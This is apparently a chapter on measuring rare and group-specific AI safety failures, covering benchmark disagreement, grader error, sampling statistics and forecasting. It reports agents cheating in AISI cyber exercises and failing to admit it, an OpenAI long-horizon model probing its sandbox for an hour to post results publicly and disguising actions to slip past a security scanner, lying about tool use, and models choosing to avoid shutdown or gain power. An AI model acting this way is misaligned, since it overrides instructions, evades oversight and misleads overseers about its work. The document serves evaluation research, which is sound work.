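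Testing a model in ten languages for five kinds of harm creates 50 groups. With 100 prompts per group, testers would need 5,000 answers per model and could measure a 10% failure rate in each group to within about 6 percentage points. That is a manageable amount of work for finding common failures.

The human checks matter because the grader may also be worse in some languages. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in both English and Amharic, but the grader correctly labels 98% of the English refusals and only 60% of the Amharic ones. The measured refusal rates would be 88% and 54%, and the whole gap would come from grader error.

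*AfriGuard* (2026) compares refusal rates for prompts in ten African languages with those for English translations of the same prompts. With a standard grader, models appeared to refuse few unsafe requests in most of the African languages, and more in English. A grader built for the project found higher refusal rates in the African languages than the standard grader did. *AfriGuard* suggests that this is partly because the new grader could read longer texts without cutting them off. The models may still be less safe in these languages, but part of the apparent gap seems to come from the measurement.

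### Scenarios

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs, to complete a task. Testers can break down an agent's failures by the situation they put it in. The UK's AI Security Institute gives agents cybersecurity exercises in which they must find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits, and it counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%.

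Each of these rates is an average over exercises. A model with a rate of 14.1% might cheat occasionally in all of them, or constantly in one exercise out of seven and never in the rest. A developer would respond to these patterns differently. In the second case, the developer could study what sets that exercise apart, perhaps an unusually tempting shortcut or an ambiguous rule.

A low average leaves more room than a high one for failures to be concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose testers run two models through 25 equally weighted scenarios, and the first cheats in 0.8% of its runs overall and the second in 60%. The first model could have cheated in 0.8% of its runs in every scenario, or in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second must have cheated in at least 15 scenarios to reach its average. Breakdowns are therefore most needed when the average is low, although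 people are more likely to ask for them when it is high.

Breaking down the results also requires an accurate count of the cheating, and asking the model afterwards is a poor way to get one. The institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Testers had also written the scenarios beforehand, so even a full table of results would cover only situations they had thought of.

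### Length of task

OpenAI trained a general-purpose model to work on hard problems by itself for very long periods, and gave some of its staff access. In 2026 the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access while it worked on the problem.

In one case, the model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on a public website. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models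 had given up when they reached the same barrier.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself.

Part of the effect of length is simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something forbidden at each step, whatever the task. The chance of at least one forbidden action is

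1 − (1 − 0.001)^number of steps

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one forbidden action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The failure is diffuse when testers count steps but concentrated when they count tasks. A test suite of ten-step tasks would give a failure rate of 1%, which would be accurate for short tasks but far too low for long ones. The real situation was probably worse, because the chance of a forbidden action probably varied from step to step. A persistent model that meets a barrier keeps trying new ways around it, and a short test ends before the model has tried many.

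OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It reported no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how common the behaviour was before or after the changes.

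Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI's openness but objected that the company was mostly catching the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them. A similar worry applies to the new tests, because they cover the kinds of misbehavior OpenAI has already seen, and a more capable model may find others.

OpenAI had designed the model for long tasks, so it could have listed "tasks lasting many hours" as a category before anyone used the model. But even with that category, testers would not have known to set up a contest with conflicting instructions and a flaw in the sandbox. They learned about that combination from the failure, which staff noticed because the deployment was small and closely watched.

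### What a safety score measures

A breakdown is only as reliable as the score it divides up. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines five popular benchmarks of harmful answers. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a grading model, its instructions, and a rule for what counts as unsafe. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to agree.

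The researchers gave every set of prompts to 13 open models, none of them a frontier model, and had all five scorers grade the same answers. Results for prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark varied widely.

| Scorer | Share of the same answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | about 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

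The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives specific harmful details. Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9), but this was true for only 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

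The models' ranking was more stable at the top and bottom than in the middle. One version of Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, whichever prompts and scorer the researchers used, but a model adapted for finance moved across nine places. A buyer choosing between two mid-ranked models could therefore find that two respectable benchmarks rank them in opposite orders.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether the benchmarks agreed about particular kinds of harm. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If "privacy" means the same thing in two benchmarks, their privacy scores should agree more closely than the privacy and fraud scores within a single benchmark.

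| Kind of harm | Agreement with the same harm in other benchmarks | Agreement with other harms in the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud and adult content narrowly pass this test. Privacy fails it badly, so a model's privacy score depends more on who wrote the benchmark than on anything the benchmarks have in common. Many of the disputed prompts were borderline, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only usable instructions.

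This is a serious problem for disaggregated evaluation. Testers break down an average to get a more specific and useful number, but for some harms that number is less trustworthy than the average. Privacy was also one of the five harms in the safety institutes' multilingual test, where a gap between two languages could depend on which definition the grader applied. Testers should at least check whether a gap remains with a different scorer before they act on it.

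Tests of agents agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four such benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It ranked last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, where models judge records of other agents' actions.

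Some disagreement is reasonable, because these benchmarks measure different things. A lack of skill can also look like safety. AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets a better score than one that succeeds. On R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. A developer who picked the model with the best single score might therefore get an incompetent agent or a judge that labels everything unsafe.

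### Weighting failures by how common they are

Safety benchmarks also seldom reflect how often each kind of request occurs in real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The refusal rates come from a safety benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

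| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column uses the formula. The paper gives figures equivalent to 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which do not follow from its inputs.

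The model failed to refuse 10.4% of harmful requests when all four categories are weighted equally, and 15.4% when they are weighted by real use, because the most common category also has one of the higher failure rates. The same calculation lowered Microsoft's error rate when the Gender Shades results were reweighted to match the makeup of an older dataset, but here the new weights are closer to actual use.

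The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts, which may be much more blatant. It also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure. This can be wrong for self-harm, since a good reply to a person in distress may be long and sympathetic.

Weighting by frequency also makes rare dangers harder to see. Self-harm accounts for only 11 of the roughly 10,600 expected failures. A self-harm failure would have to be about 800 times as harmful as one involving sexual content for the two categories to contribute equally to the expected harm. That may well be true when a life is at stake, but somebody has to make and defend that judgement. Yu and colleagues recommend accounting for severity as well as likelihood. In their review of 210 safety benchmarks, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled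 reason for the levels they chose.

Weighting the categories cannot account for a harm that has no category. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested for known risks with prompts or triggers fixed in advance, and 33 looked for new forms of risks that people already anticipated. Five covered problems that researchers knew from other work but rarely tested for, such as greater harm to vulnerable people. Only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

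## Counting rare failures in realistic use

Testers who give a model 100 prompts in each of 50 groups can measure a failure that happens one time in ten, but some dangerous failures may happen only once in millions of uses. The third of the four conditions requires enough tests of each group to measure its failure rate, and testers can calculate that number with simple probability.

### What a clean test rules out

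Suppose a model fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it handles n requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies to a long task with n steps if each step fails independently with probability p.

For a failure that happens once in 10 million requests, the formula gives these results:

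| Requests | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost exactly 100% |

If a model fails on one in ten million requests, a developer who tests it on a million requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If users then send a billion requests a day, the model will fail about 100 times a day, or once every 14 minutes. Agents could increase the number of failures further. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a future in which more than a billion people run agents continuously.

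The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. The limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After a million tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit is 3 failures per million requests, so at a billion requests a day the developer could not rule out 3,000 failures a day.

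Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If none of 3,000 patients had liver failure, the upper limit on its rate is 1 in 1,000. But if only 300 of them were over 80, the limit for that age group is 1 in 100.

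Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than ruling it out. About 300,000 tests without a failure would rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring that rate with a standard error one-tenth its size takes about 10 million tests.

### The precedent of aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software met such a requirement.

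They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for T hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

T ÷ (T + t)

After a program has run for some period without failure, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failure is one half. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must therefore first watch a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy of the program.

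An observer with good reasons to trust the software could start with more confidence. But if the goal is a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, nearly all the confidence has to come from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual ones, including good development methods, a record of success with similar products, and mathematical proofs. They concluded that even combined, these fell well short of the strictest requirements.

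Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so money rather than time now limits the number of tests. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, and pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit.

Frequent releases make language models harder to assess. Littlewood and Strigini warned that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence in the fix. OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. Each new version may behave differently, so one version's record without failures is weaker evidence about the next.

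### When a breakdown saves tests

Suppose a group makes up 1% of use, and the model fails on 1 in 1,000 of that group's inputs and on no others. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. The table compares this with a diffuse failure that has the same overall rate.

| | Concentrated in 1% of use | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failure rate in the group | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
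| Clean random tests needed to rule it out | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Clean tests needed inside the group | 3,000 | 300,000 |

If a failure occurs only in a group that makes up 1% of use, testers who know the group can skip the other 99% of inputs. The number of tests needed is multiplied by the group's share of use, so here it falls by a factor of 100.

Breaking down results by group doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to find a diffuse failure, because every input is equally likely to reveal it. It can even increase that number. If testers divided all use into 100 groups and wanted to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 separately in each one, they would need 30 million tests.

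The saving also depends on how well the testers define the group. If they know only that the failure occurs within a topic that makes up 10% of use, the failure rate for that topic is 1 in 10,000 and they need 30,000 tests. If they choose a topic that doesn't include the failure, no number of tests will find it. Even 3,000 tests without a failure in the right group would leave the other 99% of use untested.

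Some warning signs make rare failures only slightly easier to find. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. Concentrating on these conversations would only roughly halve the number of tests needed to find a failure.

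Kim and colleagues found much stronger patterns in school arithmetic problems. They wrote templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each one about 100,000 ways, and tested three small models on the resulting problems. In one template, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from problems containing the fraction 2/7, a group nobody would have listed in advance. In other templates, a single value accounted for 86% of the errors by a Qwen model and 81% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

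The team then had a program find these values. It starts by filling in the blanks at random, records which values appear in the failures, uses those values more often in the next round, and repeats. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than random testing to reach the same precision. For the Qwen model on one template, the reduction grew from a factor of 3.7 to 16.4 when the answer was a majority vote of 16 attempts instead of 4. Voting removes most occasional errors, so those that remain come mainly from inputs the model repeatedly gets wrong.

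This is good evidence that rare failures can be highly concentrated, but it comes from a favourable case. The blanks in the templates gave the program a short list of properties to search, whereas a request for help with a dangerous act has no such blanks. The researchers also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study.

### Testing more where the risk is higher

Testers who concentrate on a risky group get a distorted overall failure rate unless they correct for it. They can do this with stratified sampling, in which they divide the inputs into groups, test a chosen number from each, and average the groups' failure rates, weighting each by the group's share of real use.

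Suppose evaluators test 10,000 inputs from a risky 1% of use and find 12 failures, then test 10,000 from the remaining 99% and find none. The raw failure rate is 12 in 20,000, or 60 per 100,000. The corrected rate, which weights each group by its share of use, is 0.01 × 0.12% + 0.99 × 0%, or 1.2 per 100,000.

That estimate is much less certain than it looks, mostly because of the ordinary inputs that seemed safe. They produced no failures in 10,000 tests, but by the rule of three, their failure rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000, which is 25 times the estimate for all use.

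The precision of the corrected rate follows from a formula in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016). The variance is the sum of each stratum's own variance multiplied by the square of its share. For the concentrated and diffuse failures in the earlier table, 100,000 tests give these standard errors around a true rate of 1 per 100,000:

| | All tests random | Half the tests in the 1% group |
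|---|---|---|
| Concentrated failure | 1.0 per 100,000 | 0.14 per 100,000 |
| Diffuse failure | 1.0 per 100,000 | 1.4 per 100,000 |

Stratified sampling makes the estimate seven times as precise for the concentrated failure. It makes the estimate less precise for the diffuse failure, because half of the tests go to inputs that carry only 1% of the weight in the estimate.

The image-sharing site Pinterest has used a related method daily for more than a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model. Every item has at least a small chance, and the estimate weights each selected item by one divided by its chance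 of selection. The risk score affects only which items the system examines, not whether it counts them as violations. A poor score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains for a similar method. Pinterest can also break down a single day's sample by country, part of the site or age of the content.

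### Replaying real conversations

Pinterest measures content that people have already seen. A developer about to release a model wants to know the failure rate beforehand. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper that OpenAI published in June 2026, tested a way of forecasting it. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
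2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate and self-harm to lying about tool results. The sample left out business customers, OpenAI's coding product, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. The forecasts therefore describe ordinary chat better than they describe agents. Because the prompts came from real users, the replayed conversations looked much less like tests to the model than standard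 evaluations did.

These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

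OpenAI's usual tests rely on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the simulation across three releases, using kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

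Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so each comparison was a tie. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The headline percentages also cover only large changes, which nobody can identify before release. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16. The simulation still looks better, but by less than the headline percentages suggest.

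For GPT-5.4, the team also compared the simulation with a simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the scoring rule the team had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The team had revised its forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes.

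The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Chance can't explain an error that large, since 200,000 conversations would produce about 70 cases at the real rate but only 3 or 4 at the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The median error was a more modest factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

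Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, websites and other systems. For coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. That model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model trying to tell real records from simulated ones mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model had none of these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

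### How rare a failure the simulation can find

After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. It calculated that this ruled out any new kind occurring in more than about 0.003% of conversations, or 1 in 35,000. By the rule of three, 700,000 clean tests should rule out anything more common than about 1 in 233,000. The team's limit is looser because the team assumed that the search would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

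Even the assumption about ten appearances is largely untested. The main evidence for it is that the search, when applied retrospectively, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but calculator hacking was fairly common. A behaviour just below the 0.003% limit would still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies.

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. They suggest stratified sampling, but warn that it would not be enough if a new model has abilities that old conversations do not bring out.

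The simulation's 20 categories are kinds of misbehaviour, and each forecast is still an average over all users and topics. Breaking the results down by user group or topic would make rare failures even harder to detect. A group that makes up 1% of use would have about 2,000 conversations in a sample of 200,000. If none of them showed a failure, the upper limit on that group's failure rate would be about 1 in 670.

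### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

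*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where the public data fell short. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others. Public chats are therefore useful for checking common failures in conversation, but they are a poor guide to failures in the long tasks where OpenAI's agents have caused trouble.

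### Mistakes by the grader

All these calculations depend on someone recognising the failures. When a drug study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied.

False alarms were already a problem in counting users in crisis, and they matter more when failures are rarer. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs would give these results in 10 million outputs:

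| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are real failures (90 of about 10,090), and the share of outputs flagged is about 100 times the true failure rate. A grader that is right 99.9% of the time is excellent for measuring a failure rate of 10%, but almost useless on its own for measuring one of 0.001%.

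Testers who know the grader's error rates can correct for them with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.1009% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.001%, which is correct. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the testers had estimated the false alarm rate at 0.098% instead of 0.1%, the result would be more than three times the true failure rate. At 0.102%, it would be negative. Even if people checked 10 million harmless outputs, the standard error of the estimated false alarm rate would be about as large as the failure rate itself.

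Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a way to include this uncertainty in a confidence interval. They also show which way an uncorrected rate will be wrong. It is too high when the true rate is below

false alarm rate ÷ (false alarm rate + miss rate)

and too low when the true rate is above it. For the grader in the example, the dividing line is about 1%.

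Having people check the flagged outputs is a more practical remedy for false alarms. In the example, they would read about 10,000 outputs instead of 10 million and confirm the 90 real failures. Dobi and colleagues describe a similar safeguard at Pinterest, where experts review the most influential flagged items before accepting that a sudden rise is real.

Checking the flagged outputs does not reveal failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches a fraction r of failures and flags none in n tests, the rule of three limits only the rate of failures it would catch, and the upper limit on the true rate is 3 ÷ (r × n). *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that model graders caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in agents that handle customers' transactions. If a grader catches that fraction of failures, the upper limit after a clean test is five times as high as it would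 be for a grader that catches them all. If the catch rate is unknown, a clean test sets no upper limit on the true failure rate.

Testers need real failures to measure the catch rate. With 100 known failures, they could measure a 90% catch rate to within about 6 percentage points, but they have no examples of a failure that nobody has yet seen. Some kinds of deception are visible only in the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. More capable graders help in the meantime. Sheahan found that GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's older models at detecting misbehaviour without raising false alarms.

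NIST's face recognition tests avoid most of this difficulty because the testers know who is in each photograph. But mistakes in the records, such as those Parker suspected, matter when false matches are rare. If 1 in 100,000 of the pairs labelled as two different people showed the same person, those pairs could account for a third of the false matches at NIST's usual false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Testers of language models have comparable records only for tasks with a definite answer, such as arithmetic, or for actions that leave a clear trace, such as an agent opening a forbidden file.

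## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same request can get a refusal one moment and a harmful answer the next. An ordinary test records one answer to each input and marks it as a pass or a failure. A model that complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts will therefore nearly always get the same mark as a model that always refuses. Testers can tell the two apart by measuring the probability of failure instead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of an input as the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows a given behaviour.

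### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues found a gap between the results of giving Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests once each and the results of sampling 10,000 answers to each request. The gap appeared in all five models they tested.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully when asked once | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
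| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When each request is asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 differ by only two requests out of 313 (five against three, or 1.6% against 1.0%). Repeated sampling separates them clearly. The last column counts every request that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it does not give the chance that a single answer is harmful. If the grader wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, those errors alone would raise that column to about 63%. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader made such mistakes much less often.

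The experiment took more than 3 million answers per model, and 10,000 samples would still usually miss a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million. Researchers have tried to use fewer samples by extrapolating from the riskiest inputs in a small test, or by making failures artificially common and then correcting for that.

### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to use a test of perhaps 1,000 queries to predict the riskiest query among 100,000. Their method has five steps:

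1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the queries scored at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log(share) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in real use. This gives ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

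The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a straight line as the level rises, once the level is high enough. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores behave this way. They justify the assumption informally, by analogy with the regular way a model's errors shrink during training, so the accuracy of the line's forecasts is a better reason to trust it.

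Suppose testers measure 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the tenth riskiest has a probability of 0.00000001, and the scores of the ten riskiest lie exactly on a line. The tenth riskiest query of 1,000 approximates the riskiest query in a sample of 100.

| Number of queries | −log p of the riskiest | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 18.42 | −2.91 | 0.00000001 |
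| 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.30 | −0.83 | 0.10 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1.15 | −0.14 | 0.32 |

In this example, each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.69 to the score, which halves −log p and so replaces p with its square root. No query in the test had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, but the testers should expect 100,000 queries to include one with about a 10% chance of producing it.

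One unusual query can change the forecast a great deal. If the riskiest query in the test had a probability of 0.001, a line through the same two ranks would give a forecast of 38% for 100,000 queries. If that query's probability were 0.00001, the forecast would be 1.1%. A fit to all ten scores would usually change less, but ten points are still very few.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests concerned misuse. For each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, a language model wrote 100,000 different queries meant to draw out harmful information. Jones and colleagues then made forecasts from small subsets of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger subsets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic developed them.

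When the team used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the sizes they tried. The average error over all sizes was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% outside the factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Most of those errors probably involved very small probabilities, since the average error was less than 2 percentage points.

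The team compared its method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The log-normal forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the new method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The difference was much larger for forecasts of the share of queries that would exceed a given elicitation probability, such as 50%. The new method was typically wrong by a factor of about 6 and the log-normal by a factor of at least 2,000. The bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the extreme ones.

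Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned choices, in which nobody asks the model for anything harmful. They generated 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model), each giving the assistant a particular job and personality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of which would increase its power, avoid a shutdown or copy important data elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose this option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal forecasts.

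A developer most needs a forecast when no prompt in the test has yet made the model prefer the bad option. In those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage was smaller. The questions were also artificial, and a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does with real tools.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecasting method outside language models. It also describes fine-tuning a model so that forecasts of its highest risk scores become more accurate. That would make the risk easier to plan for, but the risk could still be high.

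### Many small risks

A forecast of the riskiest query can miss the danger from all the others. If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and found that it can be high even when no single query has a high probability. For instance, 100,000 queries with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each would produce five failures on average and at least one failure 99% of the time. A developer who looked for a single dangerous query would find none.

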